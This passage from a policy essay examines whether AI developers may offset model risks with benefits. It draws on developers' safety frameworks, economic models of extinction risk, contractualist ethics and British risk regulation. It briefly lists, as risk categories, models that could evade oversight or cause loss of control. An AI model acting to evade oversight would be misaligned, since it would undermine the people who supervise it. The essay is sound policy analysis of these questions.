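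A report that rates harms before mitigation is more informative than one that omits a well-controlled harm. But the platforms choose their own scales, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high". They also have a reason to give low ratings to the risk that remains after mitigation, since a high rating would suggest that their measures were inadequate. The annual audit provides some protection, though auditors still need evidence of how often the controls fail.

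### Whether AI developers report model risks this way

No AI developer appears to publish its ratings for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control under either the ESRS or the Digital Services Act. Google and Meta publish assessments of their very large platforms under the Act. Those assessments can cover AI features built into the platforms, but they concern how people use a particular service and don't give a general rating of what the underlying model could do without safeguards. If the Commission designated a chatbot as a very large search engine, its provider might have to assess some misuse involving weapons, since public security is among the risks the Act lists.

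The largest US developers could eventually have to report under a version of the ESRS for companies based outside the EU. It covers groups with more than €450 million in EU turnover and a subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million, according to INC. It first applies to the 2028 financial year, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I update CSRD and CSDDD amendment directive published in the Official*, so the first reports would come out in 2029. The draft standards for these companies, in EFRAG's *ESRS-40a Exposure Draft* (2026), include one on affected communities and one on consumers and end-users.

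If those rules resembled the general ESRS, an AI developer might need to add its own disclosure about model misuse, because the standard topics do not cover it directly. Harm that someone does with the developer's product could count, even though the developer did not intend it. The developer could factor in working safeguards, but not safeguards it planned to add before its next model. For severe harm to people, it would have to put severity ahead of likelihood. It might still withhold important details, since the revised ESRS lets companies omit trade secrets and some security-related information if they disclose the omission.

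A report of this kind would not determine whether the developer could release the model. EFRAG states that the ESRS mandate no behaviour other than reporting. The factory could comply with them without a basin if it reported the danger properly, although environmental law might well require one. An AI safety framework governs the next step, when the developer decides whether to expose people to the danger.

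Disclosure rules and release rules therefore cause different problems when they are too strict or too lenient. Requiring every developer to disclose gross risk would add some work and might alarm readers, but it would not keep useful models off the market, as a ban based on gross risk would. If a company overestimates its safeguards in a sustainability report, readers may miss a hazard, but if a developer makes the same mistake in a release decision, attackers may get a dangerous model.

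## The case for weighing benefits against risks

A developer can also do harm by withholding a useful model. In the invented example, the model's help with medical research would save 3 lives a year, while its residual risk is 1 expected death from an attack. Withholding the model would remove that risk, but 3 people a year would die of diseases that the research would have treated. Supporters of netting think the developer should count those deaths too.

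### How counting only harm can favour delay

A developer that counts only harms will rate withholding a model as harmless, because a model nobody uses can't hurt anyone. Another month of testing or a stricter filter will then always look at least as good as releasing the model without it. Public pressure also pushes developers toward caution. If someone uses a model in an attack, journalists can name the victims and the company, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a year earlier.

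Delay also costs people money. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) introduced the company's first safety framework and described the aim as maximising the benefits of advanced AI while guarding against the most serious risks. Meta argued that open models give people free access to technology that is often expensive, and that the resulting competition benefits individuals and the economy. It called for "a balanced approach to risk assessment that encourages innovation". Meta had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but people who can't afford a subscription do gain from a free model.

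The argument also applies to the choice of safeguards. Suppose the developer in the example could use a stricter filter that stops 99% of attacks instead of 95%, but also blocks a third of the medical research. Expected deaths would fall from 1 to 0.2 a year, and lives saved from 3 to 2. The net gain would be 1.8 lives with the strict filter and 2 with the ordinary one. A developer that counted only harm would choose the strict filter, although more people would die overall.

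Weighing benefits can also show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that six months of work would produce a better filter, which stops 99% of attacks without blocking any research. If the developer releases the model now and never adds the new filter, the net gain is 2 lives a year. If it waits, it gains nothing for six months and 2.8 lives a year after that. Waiting saves more lives overall if people will still be using the model more than 21 months from now. If the developer hosts the model itself, it would do better still by releasing the model now and adding the new filter when it is ready. It couldn't do this with open weights, so the case for waiting is stronger for open-weight models.

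However, the bias towards delay depends on the rule. If a developer must make risk as low as possible, it can always find a reason to wait. If it only has to keep expected deaths below 2 a year, it can release the model as soon as its safeguards meet that limit, without having to consider benefits. But it would have to reject a model that caused 3 expected deaths and saved 300 lives a year, which supporters of netting consider perverse.

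### Benefit clauses in developers' frameworks

Google lets benefits affect one part of its release decision, the security of model weights. A model that has reached a Critical level needs both an acceptable residual risk and adequate security for its weights. Google may accept less security than it recommends if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". It uses the same words for models that could help with weapons, speed up AI research or evade oversight.

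The clause makes sense for security, since there is no point in guarding weights that anyone can download. But Google doesn't present it as an exception to the requirement for acceptable residual risk. Because Google can't enforce safeguards on open weights, a dangerous model should fail that requirement however useful it is, unless similar open models already exist and Google decides that its own adds little. Google doesn't explain how it would apply the two conditions to an open model.

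Benefits also influenced the security standards. Google wants safeguards to be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It thinks that defenders could use AI to respond if someone stole a model with advanced hacking abilities, so it doesn't consider higher security for such a model worth the "costs to innovation". But it recommends exceptional security for a model that could fully automate Google's AI research, even though this may substantially hinder innovation, because it expects the security to prevent more harm.

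In its 2025 framework, Meta promised that for any model below the Critical threshold, it would "take into account both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release it. Meta removed that promise from the April 2026 version without mentioning the removal in the change log. It also dropped a sentence about not unduly hindering models that could yield enormous benefits.

Meta kept a separate section on assessing benefits almost word for word, although the "tremendous potential" of advanced AI now reads "potential". In that section, Meta says that considering both benefits and risks can preserve the technology's value while keeping risk at an appropriate level. It also still lists a model's anticipated benefits at the planning stage. But its release rules don't define a role for those benefits, and Meta names no benefit large enough to replace the safeguards that a High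 model needs.

Benefits could still affect who gets access to a model. Meta sees potential value in giving trusted scientists controlled access to a version with weaker safeguards on chemistry and biology. This would preserve much of the medical benefit while exposing the model to far fewer potential attackers, so the benefits could outweigh the harms even if they would not in a public release of the same version.

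Microsoft makes benefits an additional requirement for release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that staff who recommend releasing a model must make the case that safeguards have reduced its risk to low or medium. They must also show that "the marginal benefits of a model outweigh any residual risk", and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy release. Executives then make the final decision. Under these rules, the benefit requirement can prevent the release of a medium-risk model that offers users too little, but it cannot justify releasing a model whose risk remains high.

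Other companies give benefits a smaller role. In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* from early 2025, Amazon notes that automating AI research could help solve global challenges, but it doesn't let that possibility offset the risk. If a model reaches one of Amazon's capability thresholds, the company won't deploy it without appropriate safeguards. xAI (2026) refers to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST asks organisations to understand a system's expected benefits and costs, but doesn't say how much benefit would justify a given danger.

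Google, Meta and Microsoft don't explain how they would measure benefits. Meta says measuring them is difficult because risks and benefits emerge gradually and often at different times, and because the value of scientific research is hard to separate from everything else that contributed to a discovery. Meta adds that even when a company can estimate extra revenue or productivity, people may disagree about how much it matters to society. Without a stated method, outsiders who disagree with one of these companies about a model's benefits have no calculation to check.

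### The test in numbers

The simplest formal version of the position is that a developer should release a model if its expected benefit exceeds its expected residual harm. If *G* is the gross risk, *e* is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and *B* is the benefit, the developer should go ahead when:

*B* > (1 − *e*) × *G*

With a gross risk of 20 expected deaths and a benefit of 3 lives saved, the model passes if the safeguards stop more than 85% of attempts. A more useful model could pass with weaker safeguards. If it saved 10 lives a year, safeguards that stopped just over half of attempts would be enough.

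To include income, the developer must express lives and money in the same unit. US government agencies often do this when they assess regulations, and typically value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, a model that gave a million users $100 of value each per year would count as saving 10 lives a year. With the 3 lives from medical research, this would justify release with safeguards that stopped only about 35% of attempts. Netting can let small gains to many people outweigh a considerable chance of mass murder, which is one source of the moral objections to it.

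Developers also have to count benefits the same way they count harms. If researchers could do the same work with a rival's model, the release might save 1 additional life a year instead of 3. A company can't fairly use the rival's model to reduce its own estimated harm and then claim the full benefit. Microsoft avoids this error by comparing only the added benefit with the whole residual risk.

The test also needs to compare release with the right alternatives. A model might pass if the only alternative is never releasing it, but fail if the developer could release it to hospitals first or wait for better safeguards. A developer that checks only whether the benefits outweigh the risks could miss a much safer way to provide nearly the same benefit.

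### How much risk faster growth would justify

The economist Charles Jones applied this kind of reasoning to AI as a whole in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which asks how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time, which ends the danger and keeps consumption at the level it has reached.

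Each further year therefore offers 10% more consumption with a 1% chance of losing everything. The gamble is worth taking as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times their annual consumption, since 10% divided by 1% is 10. Jones puts the current American ratio at about six, based on roughly $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption. On these figures, society should start using AI. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption matters less to them. Society should stop using AI when the ratio reaches ten.

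How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number written as γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. With Jones's starting values, the results are:

| γ | Years before society should stop | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
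|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times the starting level | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

Economists routinely use all three values of γ, yet the acceptable risk ranges from one in three to about one in forty depending on which they choose. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk were 2%, people should stop once they valued a year of life at five times their consumption. They already value it at six times, so they should never start, whatever the value of γ.

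If γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth would not justify much risk, because well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. On the scale that fits Jones's starting values, a person's well-being is 6 today. If γ is 2, the ceiling is 7, so a person should accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for infinite consumption. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the limit is 1 in 13. These limits would be lower if the economy would grow without AI, because people would give up less by refusing it. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

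Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. A person who is already rich may have little use for another car, but would probably still want another healthy decade. Jones found that if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes, a society could reasonably accept a much larger risk of extinction, even with a high γ. As a simplified example, suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year, and AI would halve it, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. If they also discount the future by 1% a year, the value of their remaining lives rises by a third, from 50 years' worth to about 67. They should then accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death in return, even if AI didn't make them any richer.

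Jones chose the 10% growth and 1% risk to illustrate the trade-off, so a developer can't use the table to decide whether to release a particular model. The table also assumes that the same people receive the gains and face the danger. A company might count only part of the harm to everyone else. If it counted half, it would behave as though the yearly risk were 0.5%. With a γ of 2, it would continue for 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total chance of extinction would be about 10% instead of 4%.

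### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats longer life as the main benefit of superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. He considers only what would be best for people alive now. In his view, building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than playing Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves dramatically.

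Suppose the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence ended ageing, so that people of every age died no more often than healthy 20-year-olds do now, they might live for about 1,400 years on average. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40. On expected lifespan alone, people should therefore prefer building superintelligence to never building it unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

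That comparison does not show that anyone should build it soon. Around 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, and each year of delay would deprive them of the chance of a much longer life. Safety research might meanwhile make the project less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% today, a year's delay improves the average person's chance of the longer life as long as it lowers that risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. The justified delay could therefore range from very short, if safety research progresses slowly, to many years, if it progresses rapidly.

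Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best course would be to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Safety researchers might learn most during that pause because they would have the actual system to study. He also warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

His result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33% instead of 97%. Using an average also obscures a conflict between young and old people's interests, since a healthy 20-year-old could wait several decades for a safer system and an 80-year-old probably couldn't.

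The result depends even more on leaving out future generations. Bostrom himself counted them in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached a very different conclusion. He argued that if a surviving civilisation could support enormous numbers of people for billions of years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Both papers weigh benefits against risks, but including the benefits to future generations almost reverses the recommendation.

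### Weighing benefits as a reason to stop

Some of the harshest critics of AI companies also want them to weigh benefits against risks. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer say that a developer should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society and halt if it exceeds the expected benefits. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, but they speak only for themselves.

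Collman and his co-authors believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, and that the worst case is the extinction of all life on Earth. If they are right, the benefits would have to be extraordinary to justify the risk. They suspect that an honest calculation would show an unacceptable level of risk whether or not it included the benefits.

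Collman and colleagues apply the test to Anthropic's reason for existing. The company has long argued that its research improves the world's understanding of AI and its dangers. They accept that the research has done this, but object that Anthropic had not published an estimate of the risk it causes alongside the risk it reduces. Without both figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company makes the world safer overall. Anthropic's later commitment to weigh benefits in its Risk Reports partly addresses this objection.

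The critique covers framework versions that the companies have since replaced. The critics' central request still applies, because none of the four main developers publishes an estimate of the total risk it expects to cause. The critics want that figure to include dangers nobody has identified yet. They also ask how reliable the safeguards are, how often tests miss a dangerous ability, and how much residual risk the company would accept. A company that relies on benefits should also state how likely and how large the main benefits are, and then either stop or explain why it thinks continuing is worthwhile.

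### Whether guesses are good enough

Nobody knows how many lives a model will save, or how likely it is to help someone start a pandemic. As with numerical limits on risk, a developer could adjust its guesses until it got the answer it wanted.

Defenders of the test reply that a developer can't avoid such guesses by leaving the numbers out. If it releases the model in the invented example, it is acting as though the benefit were worth more than 1 life a year, and if it withholds the model, as though the benefit were worth less. Writing the guess down lets other people criticise it. Collman and his co-authors likewise say that developers should put a number on their uncertainty about risk, even if the number is a guess, and revise it as they learn more. They cite NASA, which often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure along with the level at which it would halt.

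A developer doesn't always need a precise estimate of benefits either. It can work out how large the benefits would have to be to offset the risk, then judge whether that is plausible. To offset a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, the benefits must be worth at least 1 life a year, which a widely used medical tool might well provide. For the same chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, they must be worth at least 10,000 lives a year. A company would need strong evidence to claim benefits that large for one model, especially if doctors could get most of that help elsewhere.

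This method is much less useful when the plausible ranges for benefit and harm overlap. If the benefit could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10 lives saved a year and the residual harm anywhere from 0.2 to 4 deaths, the net effect could be anywhere from almost ten lives saved a year to three and a half lost. Any decision implies a guess, but some guesses are better than others, and the company is not necessarily the one that should make it. A developer that earns money from the release has a reason to choose a high figure for the benefit and a low one for the harm. If it publishes both figures and its reasoning, a regulator can at least replace either one and see whether the decision changes.

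## The case against letting benefits offset harms

In the invented example, medical research saves 3 lives a year and an attack causes 1 expected death, for a net gain of 2. Even if a regulator accepted every figure, critics could still object to using the net gain to justify releasing the model. They might say that doing good doesn't excuse endangering people, that the person who dies never agreed to the risk, or that a big enough attack would leave few people to benefit from the research. They might also say that the regulator shouldn't have trusted figures from a company that wanted to sell the model.

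### Rights and good works

Under Principle 11 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), companies should respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to other people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. The Principles are not legally binding, but the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously.

The UN's commentary in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 11* says companies may do other things to promote human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights throughout their operations". This is because respecting rights is a minimum standard for every company, regardless of what governments do or national law requires, while promoting them is optional. A mining company that builds a school helps the pupils, but it still may not pollute the villagers' water. Each villager has a separate claim to clean water,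 and the pupils can't give up that claim for them.

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project applies the Principles to technology companies. Its November 2023 announcement, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, introduced three papers and argued that the Principles can help companies develop and deploy generative AI responsibly. A supplement, the *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, classifies risks by the rights they threaten. It covers the use of models as well as their development and deployment, so a developer that followed it would also have to consider what customers might do. This approach starts from the people a model could hurt. If a chatbot reveals someone's medical records, the harm to that person's privacy stays in the assessment however much the chatbot helps other patients. The ESRS likewise forbids netting positive impacts against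 negative ones.

Principle 11 is harder to apply to a release decision, because releasing a model creates only a chance of harm. Under the commentary, companies should take "adequate measures" to prevent and mitigate harm, but they need not reduce the risk to zero. A contribution to medicine doesn't excuse inadequate safeguards, but a developer with adequate ones has arguably not failed to respect anyone's rights and so has nothing to offset. The Principle doesn't specify whether safeguards that stop 95% of attempts at misuse are adequate, and someone deciding that could reasonably consider how much medical research a stricter filter would block.

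Supporters of netting can point out that the commentary is about a company's "other commitments or activities", such as charity, whereas the medical research comes from the same model as the danger, and the developer may be unable to provide one without the other. Their best argument is that patients also have rights, since international law recognises rights to health and to a share in the benefits of science. But under the Principles, companies are mainly expected to avoid infringing rights, and governments are expected to do most of the work of fulfilling them. A developer that withholds a medical tool has therefore not wronged patients in the way that one with careless safeguards may have wronged a poisoner's victims.

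### People who face the risk without the benefit

The people the research saves and the person the attack kills are probably strangers to each other. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) says an analysis should begin by identifying who faces the risk, who benefits and who decides. It should then look for combinations of these roles that raise ethical problems. A patient who chooses a dangerous operation has all three roles. With an AI model, the developer decides and profits, its customers benefit, and a commuter who dies in a poison attack may never have used the model.

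T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) supports a related objection to adding up gains and losses. On his view, called contractualism, an action is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each person objects only on his or her own behalf, so small gains to many people don't combine into one large claim. In Scanlon's example, a television worker is trapped under equipment that gives him painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, $100 of value for each of a million users couldn't justify a death, even though a cost-benefit calculation might treat that total as equal to saving 10 lives. The argument helps less when lives are at stake on both sides, because a person who would be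 saved has as strong a claim to live as a person who would be killed.

Objections based on consent are harder to defend. A rule against endangering people without their permission would forbid driving, because every car journey puts pedestrians at slight risk and the driver can't ask them all first. It would also forbid aircraft, chemical plants and gas boilers.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, tries to avoid this result while keeping a right against risk. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if there is a good enough reason. One such reason is that the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving could qualify, because pedestrians also travel in cars, rely on ambulances and receive deliveries. An AI release might qualify for people who can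 use the model or will get the medicines it helps to discover. It would be harder to justify exposing people in a country where the developer doesn't offer the model and the medicines are unlikely to arrive.

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge people's complaints before or after anyone knows who will suffer. Johann Frick, who applies contractualism to such risks in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), developed the "ex ante" version, which compares people's prospects beforehand. Driving is easy to defend on this version because most people gain more from it than they lose through a tiny chance of death. On the "ex post" version, people's complaints depend on what actually happens to them. Somebody will almost certainly die on the roads, and that person's loss is greater than any one driver's convenience, so this version seems to prohibit driving. *The Luckless and the Doomed*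 takes this problem seriously but argues that the ex post version is still viable.

The ex ante version could be very permissive towards AI developers. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, but each person's chance of dying is only 1 in 800,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, each person's complaint is worth about $12.50 a year. A customer who gains $100 has a stronger claim, so this version might permit the release even if many of the people at risk gain nothing. It would be much stricter about a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, because each person's complaint would then be worth $10,000.

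Under ex ante contractualism, a developer could weaken each person's complaint by spreading the same number of expected deaths over more people. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that this view has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge risks ex post instead. A stricter ex ante rule would allow a risky activity only if nobody could expect to be worse off because of it. To satisfy that rule, a developer might have to strengthen its safeguards or share the benefits more widely.

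Compensation could also make a risk easier to justify, but *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims should receive a reasonable amount of it. Compensation also couldn't reach the people a disaster killed, and the amount owed could be more than any developer could pay. At $10 million a death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would call for $100 trillion, which is close to a year of the world's economic output.

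The strongest reply to the consent objection is that withholding a model also affects people who had no say, such as patients whose treatment is delayed. Governments approve roads and vaccines knowing that a few people will die, and if no option has everyone's consent, they could reasonably choose the one with the fewest deaths. This argument is persuasive if lives are at stake on both sides and everyone shares the benefits and the danger, because release would then improve each person's chance of survival. It is much less persuasive if the benefit is mostly income or convenience, or if it never reaches the people at risk.

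### Losses that end later benefits

Later benefits can help repair a financial loss caused by a release, but a catastrophe that nobody survives would end those benefits too. With a 1% chance of such a catastrophe each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A developer that compared this year's benefits with this year's expected deaths would leave out everything that depends on humanity's survival.

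Even a much smaller harm may justify waiting if nobody can undo it. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who are unsure how large or likely an irreversible harm is should accept some cost now to keep the option of preventing it later, while they learn more.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights. There is a 90% chance that releasing them saves 10 lives a year and a 10% chance that it causes 50 deaths a year. The expected gain is 4 lives a year, or 40 over ten years, so the release passes a simple benefit test. But if the developer could find out which case was true by waiting a year, it would release the weights only if they were safe, and would save an expected 9 lives a year for the remaining nine years, or 81 lives. The developer should therefore wait, even though releasing now would be better than never releasing.

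The economist Martin Weitzman was concerned with outcomes so extreme that the calculation becomes unreliable. The example so far has included only attacks that kill 1,000 people, with a residual chance of 1 in 1,000 a year. The table adds larger attacks under two assumptions about how quickly the chance of an attack falls as the death toll rises.

| Deaths in the attack | Expected deaths a year if attacks ten times larger are 100 times less likely | Expected deaths a year if they are 5 times less likely |
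|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 8 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 16 |
| 100 million | 0.00001 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001 | 64 |
| **Total** | **1.1** | **127** |

A model that saves 3 lives a year passes the benefit test under one assumption and fails it badly under the other. The developer couldn't tell from records of small attacks which assumption was right. In the worse case, about half of the expected deaths come from an attack on a scale nobody has seen.

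Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this problem is hard to avoid. People have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary, and allowing for error in that estimate makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest. The probability of these outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse, a pattern Weitzman calls a fat tail. Each further loss also hurts people more as they get poorer. In his model, this effect grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected loss has no upper limit. He calls this result the "dismal theorem", and it holds for any finite amount of data.

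To get a usable answer, Weitzman limits the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, expressed as a multiple of consumption per person. If that value is 1,000 and γ is 2, well-being on his scale is 1,001 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being is therefore 1,000 today and zero after a catastrophe that ends all life. A 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe lowers expected well-being by 5 units, as much as cutting consumption to a sixth of today's level would. Society should therefore give up as much as 83% of its consumption to remove the danger. The figure would be 33% if survival were worth 100 times consumption and 98% if it were worth 10,000 times. The answer depends heavily on this value, yet Weitzman admits that nobody can be confident about it.

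Weitzman developed the argument for climate change but included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other possible disasters. He thought climate change was the most worrying and that each of the others might need its own analysis. The theorem matters less when people have good reason to think the damage is limited or very unlikely. For example, Weitzman worried less about genetically modified crops because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, and less about asteroids because scientists know roughly how often they have hit the Earth. There is also a rough limit on how many people a known poison can kill if someone has to spread it by hand. A new pathogen or a loss of control over AI has no such clear limit, and there is no long record from which to estimate the odds.

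Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Weitzman had already accepted that a modeller could remove the infinite loss by assuming a limit, but objected that the result would then depend on a limit nobody could justify. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem. He also didn't want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis. If the worst outcomes of AI have no known limit, a developer's estimate of net benefit may depend mostly on assumptions about events that have never happened.

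*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians may delay when the burdens of acting come now and the benefits much later. The odds may also be impossible to estimate. The strictest form of precaution, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

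The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. The first either pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second either pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second. Following John Rawls, Gardiner would use maximin only if there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about the gains they would give up.

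AI doesn't seem to meet the last of these conditions. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. His example is a technology that might produce $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it, even though society could easily bear the loss. A society that followed maximin might also spend so much on preventing one uncertain catastrophe that it couldn't afford to prevent a severe harm with a 90% chance of happening.

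Sunstein would instead ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. This is still a rough form of weighing, but it doesn't need exact probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is a real possibility, nobody knows the odds, and waiting for more information would be imprudent. He names AI as one possible case.

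Supporters of netting can answer that withholding AI might also lead to a catastrophe. For example, a natural pandemic might kill millions of people whom an AI-designed vaccine would have saved. Weitzman similarly asked how to compare the extreme risks of climate change with those of possible remedies such as nuclear power. Deaths during a delay are permanent too, and Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in that nobody can go back in time. But a developer making this argument would need evidence that its model makes catastrophe less likely overall, not just that it makes software cheaper or office work faster.

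### When the developer estimates its own benefits

In Hansson's terms, a developer that decides for itself whether benefits offset harms is both the decision-maker and a beneficiary, while most of the people at risk are outsiders. Its staff could die in a pandemic like anyone else, but their salaries and shares depend on the company's success.

A small bias can change the decision. Suppose accurate estimates are 3.5 lives saved and 4 expected deaths a year, so the model should fail the test. If the developer overstates the benefit by 10% and understates the harm by 10%, its estimates become 3.85 lives saved and 3.6 deaths, and the model passes. A reviewer might consider both of the developer's figures reasonable.

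Benefits are especially hard to check. An outside tester can give a model dangerous tasks and repeat the developer's experiments, but there is no comparable test for how many lives the model will save through research over the next decade. If the promised medicines don't appear, the developer can say they need more time. Estimates of rare harms are also hard to disprove. If a developer put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance were 1 in 100, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without an attack.

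Honest mistakes can also lead to harmful releases if each developer decides for itself whether benefits outweigh harms. Suppose five companies are considering releasing similar models that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one releases its model is then 67%. The company that goes ahead will tend to be the one whose assessment is the most overoptimistic.

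The best answer from supporters of offsetting is that developers have the same conflict of interest when they rate residual risk. A company barred from counting benefits would have fewer figures to distort, but it could still exaggerate how well its safeguards work. Supporters could instead propose that an independent body weigh the benefits against the harms. Drug regulators already do this, using trials that manufacturers usually pay for but that must follow the regulators' rules.

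The comparison with medicines is imperfect, because a patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects and can usually refuse it. An AI regulator would have to consider people who could be harmed without benefiting or having a choice. The regulator would also depend on developers for much of its information, and public pressure might make it too cautious.

### Which objections would remain if a regulator decided

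The argument about incentives applies only when the developer offsets harms with benefits, because an independent regulator would not profit from the release. The rights argument applies no matter who does the offsetting. Under it, even a regulator couldn't use medical benefits to excuse inadequate safeguards, though it might consider them when deciding what counts as adequate. Scanlon's view also rules out offsetting by anyone if that means adding up small gains until they outweigh someone's death.

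Other arguments about distribution leave more room for benefits. Hansson would let a regulator consider whether the people at risk gain from a fair system of risk-taking, and Frick's approach would let the regulator compare those people's individual prospects. Neither would let the regulator approve a release just because the total gain was larger than the total loss.

The argument from irreversibility allows weighing benefits against harms in principle. Sunstein still weighs what society would lose by taking precautions, and Weitzman sees a use for cost-benefit analysis. But an independent regulator wouldn't know the odds of an unprecedented catastrophe much better than the developer does. If the comparison depended mainly on those odds, the regulator would need another basis for its decision, such as a fixed limit on risk.

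## Setting a limit first and weighing benefits below it

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk and still consider benefits. It could forbid the release of any model above the limit, however useful, and weigh benefits only in decisions about models below it, such as which of two filters to use. Factory regulators have worked this way for decades, while the rules for medical devices and drugs give benefits a larger role.

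### Britain's three regions of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates the risks that work poses to employees and the public. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), it sorts risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out an activity in the "unacceptable" region whatever its benefits. In the "tolerable" region, people put up with a risk in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Risks in the "broadly acceptable" region are so small that HSE does not usually ask for further action.

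| Type of risk | HSE's figure | What the figure marks |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's chance of death | 1 in 1,000 a year | Top of the tolerable region |
| The chance of death for a member of the public who has the risk imposed "in the wider interest of society" | 1 in 10,000 a year | Top of the tolerable region |
| Anyone's chance of death | 1 in 1 million a year | Top of the broadly acceptable region |
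| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year | Top of the tolerable region |

Most British industries stay well below the upper limits. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000.

In the tolerable region, an operator has to compare the cost of each extra safeguard with the risk it would remove. A 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, established that the operator may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to that risk. A safeguard can therefore be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

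HSE combined these rules because it thought each would fail alone. Limits are based on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum protection, but regulators who rely on them tend to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits avoids that problem but sets no upper limit on risk. Regulators can also require the best available technology, but HSE points out that this would require furniture makers to have the same clean rooms as a pharmaceutical factory.

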